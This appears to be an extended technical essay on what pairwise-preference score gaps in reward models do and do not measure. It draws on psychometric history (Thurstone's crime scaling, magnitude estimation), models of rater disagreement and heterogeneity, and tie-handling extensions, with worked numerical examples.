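An experiment by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo shows that equal differences can produce different choice frequencies. Prison inmates in Michigan had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They were right 85% of the time when the rectangles had similar shapes, but only 67% of the time when the shapes were very different, even though the difference in area was the same.

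He and Natenzon study a model that allows for this by dividing the difference in utility by a distance, $d(A,B)$, which is larger when two options are harder to compare:

$$P(A,B)=F\left(\frac{u(A)-u(B)}{d(A,B)}\right)$$

Here $F$ is any curve that rises steadily and treats the two options symmetrically. The logistic function is one example.

Suppose raters compare two pairs of responses. The first pair is two copies of a condolence letter, one with a mildly tactless sentence added. The difference in utility is 1 and the distance is 0.25. In the second pair, a user has discovered a brother's tax fraud, and one reply recommends reporting it while the other recommends silence out of loyalty. The difference in utility is 3, and the distance is also 3 because the replies appeal to very different considerations. Dividing the difference in utility by the distance gives 1/0.25 = 4 for the letters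 and 3/3 = 1 for the fraud. With a logistic curve, raters pick the better letter 98% of the time and the better advice about the fraud 73% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would learn a gap four times as large for the letters, although their difference in utility is only a third as large.

In He and Natenzon's usage, "strength of preference" means the ratio itself. Someone who adopts this usage can say that score gaps measure strength, but "strength" then no longer means how much worse one response is.

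The distance between two replies resembles the noise that sets the unit of the scores, and in some versions of the model it is that noise. The two letters share nearly all their text, so a rater who overrates one will probably overrate the other by a similar amount, and the shared error cancels when they are compared. This doesn't happen with replies that have little in common. More careful raters would make fewer errors on both pairs, but the letters would probably still be easier to compare.

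He and Natenzon prove that this model fits a set of choice frequencies exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. For example, if raters pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, moderate transitivity requires them to pick A over C more than 60% of the time, while Debreu's model requires at least 80%. The choice frequencies for rectangles, lotteries and frog calls all satisfy moderate transitivity but violate Debreu's stricter requirement. He and Natenzon also cite a review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which reports that people frequently violate the stricter requirement.

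Their proof works by ranking the options, using the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on as utilities, and then choosing distances that reproduce the choice frequencies. Any finite set of choices that fits the model therefore also fits evenly spaced utilities. Without an independent restriction on the distances, the choices show which responses are better but not which differences are larger.

Such restrictions are sometimes reasonable. If a developer makes all the replies to a prompt by editing the same sentence of one text, the distances may be nearly equal, and the model then reduces to one based on differences alone. But most preference datasets mix near-copies with replies that differ in length, content and moral outlook.

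### Keeping the order without the logistic curve

Some psychologists would keep the link between frequency and strength but think a logistic curve is too strong an assumption. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, assume only that people are more likely to choose an option when they prefer it more strongly. They leave the shape of the curve open, consistent with Kellen and colleagues' more general recommendation that psychologists not specify in detail how behaviour depends on hidden quantities.

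In one hypothetical example, a person makes pairwise choices among a 50% chance of $40, a 10% chance of $100, and $25 for certain. The person picks the $40 gamble over the certain $25 in 90% of choices and over the $100 gamble in 75%, and picks the $100 gamble over the certain $25 in 60%. These frequencies fail the additivity test, because 75% and 60% imply 82% for the first pair, not 90%. With enough data, an analyst would have to reject the logistic model. But if strength is a difference in utility, the order of the frequencies still implies that the $40 gamble is further above the $100 gamble than the $100 gamble is above the certain $25.

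The order of the choice frequencies does not show how much further apart one pair is than another. Taking the log-odds of 75% and 60% as measures of strength would give a ratio of 2.7, but any ratio above 1 fits the order. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter can narrow the range by assuming a specific theory of how people value gambles, in which one number represents the person's attitude to risk. In this example, the order of the three frequencies limits that number to a narrow range. A different order would be compatible with both seeking and avoiding risk, even though a model with a fixed curve could produce a precise estimate on one side. No comparably simple theory connects the wording of a chatbot's reply to its moral badness, so the order of moral comparisons will usually be compatible with a wider range of values.

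The choice of curve determines how much larger the medicine difference is than the white-lie difference. The logistic function converts their frequencies of 98% and 88% into gaps of 4 and 2, which makes the medicine difference twice as large. It would be about 1.8 times as large with normally distributed errors, and about 7 times as large with errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional extreme values. All three curves reproduce both frequencies exactly, so "twice as much" comes from the choice of curve unless midpoints or other comparisons support it.

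If raters find the two pairs about equally easy to compare, the choice frequencies still support the claim that the medicine difference is larger. If they do not, the frequencies show only that most raters prefer the sound advice to the adult dose and tactful silence to the white lie. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter's framework also covers He and Natenzon's model, but there it recovers the order of differences divided by distances.

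Even this weaker reading requires repeated judgements of each pair. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter recommend at least 20 choices per pair for standard statistical tests, or at least a handful for Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions. A developer with only one judgement per pair has to infer the order of the frequencies from the reward model's predictions, and should check that order by collecting repeated judgements on a sample of pairs.

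## Learning from a century of scaling the seriousness of crimes

Psychologists turned moral comparisons into numbers long before developers trained reward models on them. They also compared the resulting scales with people's direct estimates of how serious each offence was, which developers rarely do. The two kinds of scale put offences in mostly the same order but space them differently.

### Thurstone's nineteen offences

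In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to judge which offence in each pair was more serious. The students compared all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including vagrancy, bootlegging, forgery, kidnapping and homicide. A student who found two offences equally serious still had to underline one, even if that meant guessing.

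Thurstone reasoned that if 90% of students judge crime A worse than crime B, and only 55% judge B worse than crime C, then A and B are much further apart in seriousness than B and C. He wanted to measure seriousness as the students judged it, and accepted that they might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

All four sex offences ranked above all the property offences. Rape came first and homicide second, although 56% of the students picked homicide when they compared the two directly. Rape ranked higher because of its results against the other offences. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be due to unreliable data, and an evenly divided population would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty. A Bradley–Terry model can likewise score one response above another even when most raters who compared the two directly chose the other.

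### From percentages to distances

Thurstone's theory resembles the random-utility model behind Bradley–Terry, but with normally distributed errors. Each offence has a typical seriousness $S$, and on a given occasion it may seem more or less serious than that. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, called the spread of these impressions the discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$. The distance between two offences is then

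$$S_1-S_2=x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

$x_{12}$ is the observed percentage converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The correlation $\rho$ describes whether a judge who views one offence harshly tends to view the other harshly at the same moment.

The equation has too many unknowns to solve if every pair has its own correlation, so Thurstone described five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and all dispersions are equal, which makes distance proportional to $x_{12}$. The Bradley–Terry model is nearly the same as Case V but uses a logistic curve. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

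He nevertheless assumed equal dispersions when he calculated the scale values for the 19 offences, because the arithmetic would otherwise have been too laborious. He set the zero at vagrancy, the offence that students judged least serious, and his unit was the standard deviation of the perceived difference between two offences. A reward model's scale likewise has an arbitrary zero and a unit that is an amount of noise.

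Thurstone then dropped the assumption and estimated a dispersion for each offence. He could do this because each offence appeared in 18 pairs. If its percentages were closer to 50% than the distances implied, its dispersion had to be large. To check the results, he predicted how many students would call seduction worse than forgery. (Seduction was the crime of persuading a woman into sex, typically with a false promise of marriage.) Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a dispersion of 0.438, while forgery had a scale value of 1.562 and a dispersion of 0.613. With uncorrelated errors,

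$$x=\frac{2.273-1.562}{\sqrt{0.438^2+0.613^2}}=\frac{0.711}{0.753}=0.94$$

This corresponds to 83% of students, and the observed figure was 82%. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. That is a good fit, since the sampling error for an evenly split pair is about 3 points with 266 judges. Thurstone had summarised 171 percentages with 19 scale values and 19 dispersions, of which 36 were free because one of each was fixed to set the zero and the unit.

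### When dispersions differ

If Thurstone had kept the assumption of equal dispersions, the square root would have been 1 and the prediction would have been 76%, 6 points too low. The assumption also distorts distances inferred from percentages. An analyst who assumed equal dispersions and knew only that 82% of students had picked seduction would put the two offences 0.92 units apart, nearly 30% more than the 0.71 on Thurstone's scale. The estimate is too large because impressions of both offences varied less than the assumption implies.

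A Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for dispersion, so differences in dispersion change its score gaps. When two offences are 0.711 units apart, 87% of judges will pick the worse one if both have seduction's dispersion, but only 79% will if both have forgery's. The score gaps, in log-odds, are 1.9 and 1.35, so the first is over 40% wider although the distance is the same. The difference could be greater for chatbot responses, some of which are much more ambiguous than others.

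Part of the dispersion arises because people imagine different crimes when they read the same label. *Seriousness of Crimes* reports a survey of 158 judges on how offences compare. Eighty returned the questionnaire, another 13 sent letters of criticism instead, and many felt unable to compare crimes without knowing the details of a case. "Larceny" might bring to mind a stolen apple or car. A reward model's raters see the full responses, which removes this source of variation, but they may still imagine different users and consequences.

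The wording of the question can also change the dispersion. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone describes a study in which groups judged the same pairs of nationalities but answered different questions. One group chose which nationality they would rather associate with, and another chose which they would rather have their sister marry. The percentages differed considerably, but the order was essentially the same. Thurstone suggested that the question probably had a large effect on dispersion and little on order. If this holds for moral comparisons, a developer who rewrites the instructions to raters could change most of the score gaps without changing which responses the raters consider worse.

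### Repeating the study

Clyde Coombs repeated the experiment with American students and published the results as *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later* (1967). Trynes (1993) reports in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* that the ranking was largely the same, but property and violent crimes were judged more serious than before relative to sex offences other than rape, which fell from first place to second. A 1977 replication found that the trend had continued.

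Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs and definitions to 260 college students. The new scale values had a correlation of 0.51 with those of 1927, so the old values account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones, though Stone calls the similarity remarkable. Bootlegging was the clearest outlier. Students rated it lower than in 1927, when the United States still prohibited alcohol. Some of the other changes may also reflect a change in moral opinion, while others could come from sampling error or changes in dispersion.

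A scale of seriousness can change much faster than this. Thurstone had high-school students in small Illinois towns compare offences before and after watching a film about a gambler. They considered gambling much more serious afterwards. In many of the film experiments, half the effect remained six months later. A similar experiment at a large Chicago high school found only a slight effect, which Thurstone attributed to the students there seeing more films.

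Trynes also ran a new study in which 78 New Zealand students and soldiers compared 10 crimes, from cannabis possession to murder. So many pairs had unanimous or nearly unanimous results that the standard calculation didn't work, so Trynes used a method for incomplete data. Researchers in this field often follow the psychologist Allen Edwards's rule of treating a percentage as missing if it is at least 98% or at most 2%, because a few judgements near those extremes can change the estimated distance considerably. This rule would exclude the medicine pair, which has a choice frequency of 98%. A crime researcher would instead estimate the distance through intermediate offences, using pairs where people sometimes disagree about which is worse.

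*Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences* (Borg, 1988) is the replication most relevant to strength. For every pair of 10 crimes, eighty students made a forced choice and gave a ratio for how far one crime exceeded the other. The ratios correlated very highly with the choice frequencies. This seems to support reading frequency as strength, since the crimes people pick more consistently are also the ones they call worse by more. However, Borg interpreted the ratios as direct estimates of the choice probabilities. When asked how much worse one crime was, students may have answered partly based on how sure they were.

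A high correlation between two scales is also weak evidence that their spacing matches. The whole numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.95 with their own logarithms, even though on a logarithmic scale the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 5 to 10. The same caution applies to Trynes's conclusion that different scaling methods give similar results, because the evidence is mostly that the methods put crimes in a similar order.

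Borg's individual data also show that 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of students, who sorted the crimes into sets that they could not compare in seriousness. The resulting scale described the population well, but many of the students may have had no such scale in mind.

### Ratio estimates and the logarithm

In magnitude estimation, people rate the seriousness of an offence in proportion to a benchmark. In a survey that Trynes describes, the benchmark was the theft of a bicycle parked in the street, which counted as 10. Respondents would give 200 to an offence that seemed 20 times as serious and 5 to one that seemed half as serious. Researchers usually combine the answers with a geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ answers and takes the $n$th root, so that a few very large answers do not dominate the result. Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang popularised the method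 in criminology in the 1960s, and it became the most common way to measure the seriousness of crimes.

The Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman compared the two approaches in *Measurement of Moral Judgment* (1962). The scale from paired comparisons, calculated with Thurstone's Case V, was approximately a logarithmic function of the scale from ratio estimates. If $M$ is the seriousness that people estimate directly and $S$ is the value on the paired-comparison scale, then

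$$S\approx a\log M+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Equal distances on the paired-comparison scale therefore correspond to equal ratios of estimated seriousness, not to equal amounts. The following table uses invented estimates and assumes that each doubling of seriousness adds one unit to $S$.

| Offences | Estimated seriousness | Ratio | Difference in amount | Distance on the paired-comparison scale |
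|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare dodging and bicycle theft | 5 and 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Burglary and armed robbery | 80 and 160 | 2 | 80 | 1 |
| Fare dodging and burglary | 5 and 80 | 16 | 75 | 4 |

The first two pairs are equally far apart on the paired-comparison scale, although the difference in amount is 16 times as large for the second. The third pair is four times as far apart as the second but has a slightly smaller difference in amount. Anyone who reads the distances as differences in amount would therefore put the second and third pairs in the wrong order.

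If the same relationship held for chatbot responses, a gap of 4 would not mean "twice as much worse" as a gap of 2. Let $k$ be the factor by which one unit of score gap multiplies badness. The white lie would be $k^2$ times as bad as tactful silence, and the adult dose of paracetamol would be $k^4$ times as bad as the sound advice. If the two better responses were equally bad, with a badness of 1, the medicine difference relative to the white-lie difference would be

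$$\frac{k^4-1}{k^2-1}=k^2+1$$

This is always more than 2, because $k$ is greater than 1. The medicine difference is five times the white-lie difference with $k=2$, and 3.25 times with $k=1.5$. These figures assume that the two better responses are equally bad, but they may not be. With $k=2$, if the sound advice had a badness of only 0.1, the adult dose would have a badness of 1.6, and the medicine difference would be 1.5, half the white-lie difference of 3. We can't determine which case applies from score gaps within prompts, because they don't measure how bad the two better responses are relative to each other.

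Every offence on Thurstone's list has some seriousness, so one can be twice as serious as another. But some responses are not bad at all. No response can be 16 times as bad as a harmless one, because the harmless one has zero badness, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Ekman's relationship could therefore hold among harmful responses but fail between a harmful response and a harmless one, which is often the comparison developers care about most.

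### Two explanations of the curve

One explanation for Ekman's result is that impressions of grave offences vary more than impressions of minor ones. If the noise $T$ is proportional to seriousness $M$, so that $T=cM$, a small increase $dM$ adds $dM/(cM)$ to the paired-comparison scale. These increases sum to $\frac{1}{c}\log M$. On this account, the ratio estimates show the true amounts of seriousness, and the paired-comparison scale compresses them because it uses noise as its unit.

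Alternatively, the paired-comparison scale could be right and people could be using numbers strangely. Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) consider a similar disagreement, between magnitude estimates and category ratings such as scores from 1 to 9. They suggest that both kinds of answer come from the same impression, but that people convert it into numbers differently in each task. Suppose someone sees four offences as evenly spaced in seriousness. Asked for ratings, they give 1, 2, 3 and 4. Asked for ratios, they say each offence is twice as serious as the one before and give 10, 20, 40 and 80. The ratings are a logarithmic function of the magnitude estimates, the same relation Ekman found for paired comparisons, but here noise did not cause it.

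Stevens trusted the ratio estimates. *A metric for the social consensus* (Stevens, 1966) applied methods for measuring sensations such as brightness and loudness to social opinions. In magnitude estimation, people judge amounts directly, and the method needs no assumption about how errors are distributed. Thurstone's method adjusts the spacing of the scale until the errors fit a normal curve, so the distances depend on the assumption that errors are normally distributed.

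Thurstone distrusted direct estimates because people vary tremendously in how they use superlatives. In *The Measurement of Value*, he says it is better to ask only which of two things is greater. He also emphasised that his theory did not assume that the impressions themselves had magnitudes. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, he had already called it out of date to interpret such a scale as the intensity of a sensation. A user who reads score gaps as amounts of badness is therefore claiming more for the method than its inventor did.

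Recent work gives Stevens some support. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse* (2026) reports nine experiments in which people using ordinary rating scales appeared to judge a humiliating prank to be at least as immoral as a war crime involving murder. People adjust these scales to the context, much as they call a dog "big" by comparison with other pets. The absurd results disappeared when the researchers used magnitude estimation with an explicit moral benchmark. Chituc (2025), one of the researchers, explains that the ratings showed the war crime to be worse only when people saw both acts together, while magnitude estimates showed this whether people saw the acts together or separately.

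The choice of method also affected a recent study of "moral luck", the question of whether people deserve more blame when the same conduct turns out worse by chance. Replacing ratings with magnitude estimates led to essentially the opposite conclusion. These results give a good reason not to check score gaps against isolated ratings of responses to different prompts. But they do not show that an act with an estimate of 200 seems exactly 20 times as bad as one with an estimate of 10, since a method can correctly rank a war crime as worse than a prank and still get the distance between them wrong.

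Some evidence suggests that people have a sense of moral magnitude. In *Moral severity is represented as a domain-general magnitude*, people compared pairs of 20 moral violations, and their response times depended on how far apart the violations were in severity, as they do for other magnitudes. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* uses values from magnitude estimation to predict both choices and response times in moral dilemmas. Neither result establishes how acts are spaced on a scale of severity. Response times, like choice frequencies, can reflect how easily people tell two acts apart, and a model could predict choices well with either the magnitude estimates or their logarithms, depending on the noise it assumes.

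In *Successive Intervals Scaling of Paired Comparisons*, Sjöberg (1967) had people compare nine "immoral" actions in pairs and rate the size of each difference. The resulting scale agreed rather well with one made by having people sort the actions into ordered categories. This shows that people can answer questions about differences consistently. However, Sjöberg analysed the ratings with an extension of Thurstone's model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two methods didn't share assumptions.

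Magnitude estimation also has practical problems. Trynes notes that people can find it hard to think of one crime as a fraction of another, and that some researchers first train them to give numbers in proportion to line lengths. An answer of zero makes the geometric mean useless, and researchers have handled such answers differently. Critics also argue that the method has no true zero. If they are right, its numbers form only an interval scale, and statements such as "20 times as serious" have no fixed meaning.

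Ratio estimates may also depend on the benchmark. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports seven experiments with 6,075 American adults. When people started from a minor transgression and moved up to a worse one, they readily condemned the worse one more. When they started from the worse one and moved down, they often condemned the lesser transgression just as strongly. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgements fully reversed from one task to another, so even the order can depend on the task. A developer who collects ratio estimates to check score gaps should therefore use both a mild benchmark and a grave one. If raters call the adult dose ten times as bad as the white lie but don't call the white lie a tenth as bad as the adult dose, the ratios are too unreliable to settle whether one gap is twice another.

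## Separating strength from disagreement among raters

A reward model learns from the pooled judgements of many raters, usually without a record of who made which one. When 90% of those judgements favour one response, individual raters may be hesitant, or a firm majority may disagree with a firm minority, and the score gap is the same in both cases.

### Three ways to get a gap of 2.2

Suppose a dying woman keeps asking after her grandson, who is in prison, and a user wants to know what to tell her. Reply A suggests telling her the truth gently, and reply B suggests inventing a job abroad. Raters pick A 90% of the time, so the best-fitting gap is 2.2. At least three different populations could produce this result:

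| Population | Choices of A | Score gap | Two different raters disagree | One rater switches when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater wavers and picks A nine times in ten | 90% | 2.2 | 18% | 18% |
| 90% are certain of A, 10% are certain of B | 90% | 2.2 | 18% | 0% |
| 80% are certain of A, 20% have no preference and guess | 90% | 2.2 | 18% | 10% |

If every rater wavers between the two responses, the gap measures each rater's own preference relative to the noise in their choices. If every rater is certain, but some prefer A and others prefer B, the gap is only the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups, here nine to one. That ratio would be the same whether the majority thought the invented job was a monstrous lie or a slightly distasteful one. Methods that use agreement among annotators as a signal of strength have the same problem.

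Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall share who pick A. Asking the same people again provides the missing information. Count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance of raters' personal averages. Then

$$\text{disagreement between raters} - \text{disagreement within raters} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

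When every rater wavers equally, all the personal averages are 0.8 and $\tau$ is zero. When raters are split, the averages are +1 and −1, $\tau$ is 0.36, and the difference is 18 percentage points. A developer who asked 50 raters the question twice would see about nine change their answer if they all waver, and none if they are split. This assumes that raters answer afresh each time, so the developer should wait long enough for them to forget their first answer.

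### When a minority cares much more

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot that asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer other content, while a minority badly need the grant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 0.1 units of value each by getting the information and the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average user gains 1.92 units. But if everyone picks the answer that suits them, the answer without the grant wins 80% of choices, and its Bradley–Terry score is 1.4 higher.

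The same can happen with harm. Most raters might slightly prefer the funnier of two jokes about stuttering, while the few who stutter find that joke humiliating.

Some randomness in users' choices would help the minority. If all users chose with logistic noise of size 1, those who lose 0.1 units would choose almost at random, while the minority would nearly always pick the answer that mentions the grant. That answer would then win 58% of choices. But a rater can at most pick the same answer every time, so a stake of 1,000 units would count for practically no more than a stake of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that such a limit can be desirable, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

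Differences between raters also distort gaps even when everyone agrees on which response is better. Suppose half the raters see a difference of 1 in units of noise and half see a difference of 7, for an average of 4. The first half pick the better response 73% of the time and the second half 99.9% of the time. The pooled rate is 87%, which gives a gap of only 1.9. A pair on which every rater saw a difference of 2 would get a slightly larger gap, although its average difference is half the size.

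Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an approximation for this effect. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\bar d$ the average difference and $V$ its variance across raters, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B)\approx \sigma(\bar d)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar d)\,V$$

The second derivative $\sigma''$ is negative when $\bar d$ is positive, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%. More variation between raters therefore moves the choice frequency closer to 50% and shrinks the score gap.

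### Scores as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that a Bradley–Terry fit to conflicting judgements ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average share of judgements it wins against the alternatives.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to Zermelo and give a short proof. Training adjusts the score of response A until no further change lowers the loss. At that point

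$$\text{average of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_Z)}} \;=\; \text{average of } P(A \text{ over } Z)$$

where both averages run over the alternatives Z, in the proportions in which the developer sampled them. The right-hand side is A's Borda count. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for A, which rises with A's score, so a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score, so real reward models follow the rule only approximately.

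In Xing's example, most raters preferred A to both B and C, but the model ranked B first. The Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate, explains the reversal. A won 60% of judgements against each rival, while B won 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%.

If raters choose without error, each rater's contribution to a response's Borda count is the share of alternatives that rater considers worse. How much worse they are matters only because a bigger difference leaves room for more alternatives in between. The result therefore depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters value responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average value. B ranks above A when C makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but the two are almost level in the voting,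 so A overtakes B when C's share rises to 4%.

To see how often this could happen with real opinions, the same researchers took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different political groups valued each answer. Varying how often each answer appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136.

Chatbots make this dependence worse because they often produce many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of copies can affect the scores even though it isn't evidence of what people prefer. They also describe a common practice in which developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training, so that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

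If all raters had the same values and the same noise on every pair, one set of scores would fit every comparison, so with enough data the choice of alternatives would not matter.

### Hidden groups of raters

Collecting more pairs from more raters doesn't necessarily reveal groups of raters with different preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this for data in which each person makes one choice between two responses. Suppose half the raters favour honesty over kindness, and the other half favour kindness equally strongly. Any advantage a response has with one half is an equal disadvantage with the other, so the votes on every pair split 50–50, as they would if nobody cared about either value.

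Offering each person three responses can separate strength from disagreement if values depend linearly on known features of the responses. Suppose the options are a blunt truth, a tactful answer and a kind lie, with the tactful answer exactly halfway between the others. If nobody cares about honesty or kindness, a third of raters will pick the tactful answer. If half the raters gain 3 units of value from each step towards the truth and the other half gain 3 from each step towards the lie, only 5% will pick it.

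Recording which judgements came from the same rater also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of judgements from the same rater are enough to estimate the variance $V$ in their approximation, which standard methods cannot estimate from anonymous data. Without any information about raters, no method can reliably recover even the ranking of responses by average value.

### A noise level for each rater

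If a developer knows which rater made each choice, they can also estimate how noisy each rater's choices are. The log-odds of a choice are still the value difference divided by the noise, but each rater has a separate noise level. In this model, all raters share the same values and differ only in noise. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, assume the reverse, that raters have different values but the same noise level. A model that let both vary freely could not separate them, because choices determine only the ratio of the value difference to the noise.

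Suppose Ana picks the better response 73% of the time on one pair and 88% on another, which gives log-odds of about 1 and 2. Ben picks it 62% and 73% of the time, for log-odds of about 0.5 and 1. Ben's answers fit the same values as Ana's, with twice the noise. If Ben's two percentages were swapped, a difference in overall noise could not explain why his answers differ from Ana's. The two would have to differ in their values or in which pair they found harder to judge.

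To make such comparisons, the developer needs to know which rater made each judgement and to have several raters judge the same pairs. Otherwise, a rater who happened to get easy pairs would look careful. If raters also judge some pairs more than once, the developer can estimate how much of a rater's disagreement with the others comes from inconsistency.

Even with all this information, the developer can conclude that Ben's noise is twice Ana's only by assuming that they share the same values. Khorasani and colleagues decline to interpret their fitted noise scale as annotation noise for a similar reason. People may disagree because the task is unclear or because their preferences differ.

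*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested a related correction on ratings instead of choices. Raj used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and kept the 1,394 people with at least six ratings each. For each person, Raj fitted a line that converted reward-model scores into that person's ratings, then pulled the line towards the average where the data were sparse. This reduced the error in predicting new ratings by 8.58% compared with using one line for everybody, and by 9.66% for harm ratings in another dataset, PluriHarms.

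Accuracy on pairs did not change, because stretching or shifting a rater's scale keeps the responses in the same order. A steep line could come from a rater who sees large moral differences or from one who uses the ends of the scale freely.

### Inconsistent raters and permissive ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found evidence that raters' noise is related to their moral opinions, so removing noisy raters may change the average label as well as make the labels more precise. They used PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and checked whether each of 100 raters treated the two prompts alike in seven pairs of similar prompts. On the three pairs with equivalent meanings, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and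 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a rater's average harm rating. Filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section reports them as the difference between the two halves. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

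Part of the correlation could come from the limits of the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study also used ratings, so the pattern may be weaker in choices between two responses. Still, it suggests that noise in moral data can be tied to the level of the judgement, and in that case filtering would change the ratios between gaps as well as their unit. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of consistent and inconsistent raters:

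| Pair | Consistent raters pick the better response | Inconsistent raters pick it | Gap from all raters | Gap after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean joke over crude joke | 90% | 60% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Sound advice over adult dose | 98% | 94% | 3.2 | 3.9 |

The gap for the dose is almost three times the gap for the joke when all the raters are included, but less than twice the gap for the joke after filtering. A developer who filters raters therefore partly decides whose moral standards the scores reflect. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting would improve a reward model.

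They also concede that variability is often informative. They call it a "quantifiable weak preference" when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, and they accept that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating all variability this way, because some raters have no preference to express and others respond to wording or option order.

### Signs that a gap reflects disagreement

The most direct evidence comes from comparing how often different raters disagree about a pair with how often the same rater switches when asked again. If different raters disagree in 18% of cases but hardly anyone switches, the score gap mostly reflects a split between raters.

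A developer who has rater identities but no repeat ratings can check whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. 12% of raters prefer the lie in the white-lie pair, and 10% prefer the invented job in the prison pair. If the two choices were unrelated, about 1.2% of raters would pick both lies. If one group puts kindness above honesty, the share could be as high as 10%. Careless raters would turn up in both minorities too, but they would also be in the minority on pairs unrelated to honesty.

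Anonymous data can still reveal disagreement if there are enough judgements of each pair. Dong and colleagues use a form of the additivity test in which the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A should total zero. In their example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by two to one each time, so the total is 2.1. Unequal noise can also make the total differ from zero. But if all raters shared the same values and erred equally in both directions, the majority would favour the better response in every pair, and the majority preferences could not form a loop. A loop of clear majorities like this one therefore suggests that raters differ in their values or standards.

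To check a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that learns an average score and a spread for each response, then calculate the share of the total variation that comes from differences between the averages. On the data of Bai and colleagues, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but only 0.53 for the two combined. It fell because raters had followed two conflicting sets of instructions. A low share doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or change their own answers, so a developer who finds one should ask some of the raters again.

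## Adding ties and harmful-or-harmless labels

Two simple additions to the rating form can supply some of the information that plain choices lack. An "about the same" button helps set the unit of the scores, and a label marking each response as harmful or harmless helps set the zero.

### A model with ties

Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount their reasoning. Some judges cannot perceive small differences, so there should be a "threshold of sensory perception" below which a judge declares a tie. Writing $d$ for the score gap $r_A-r_B$, the model is

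$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-d}},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{1+\theta e^{d}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(A)-P(B)$$

The parameter $\theta$ controls how common ties are. At $\theta=1$ there are no ties, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. The chance of picking A is the logistic function of $d-\log\theta$, so $\log\theta$ is the tie threshold in log-odds. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) gives the chance of "A or a tie" as the logistic function of $d+\log\theta$. Labels such as "much better" would add more thresholds of this kind.

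Suppose a user wants to get out of a friend's dinner party. Response A suggests admitting to being tired, and response B suggests pretending to have flu. If the gap is 1 and $\theta$ is 2, then 57.6% of raters pick A, 15.5% pick B and 26.9% call it a tie. The gap that a developer ends up with depends on what happens to the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 1.00 |
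| Discard the ties and fit Bradley–Terry | 1.31 |
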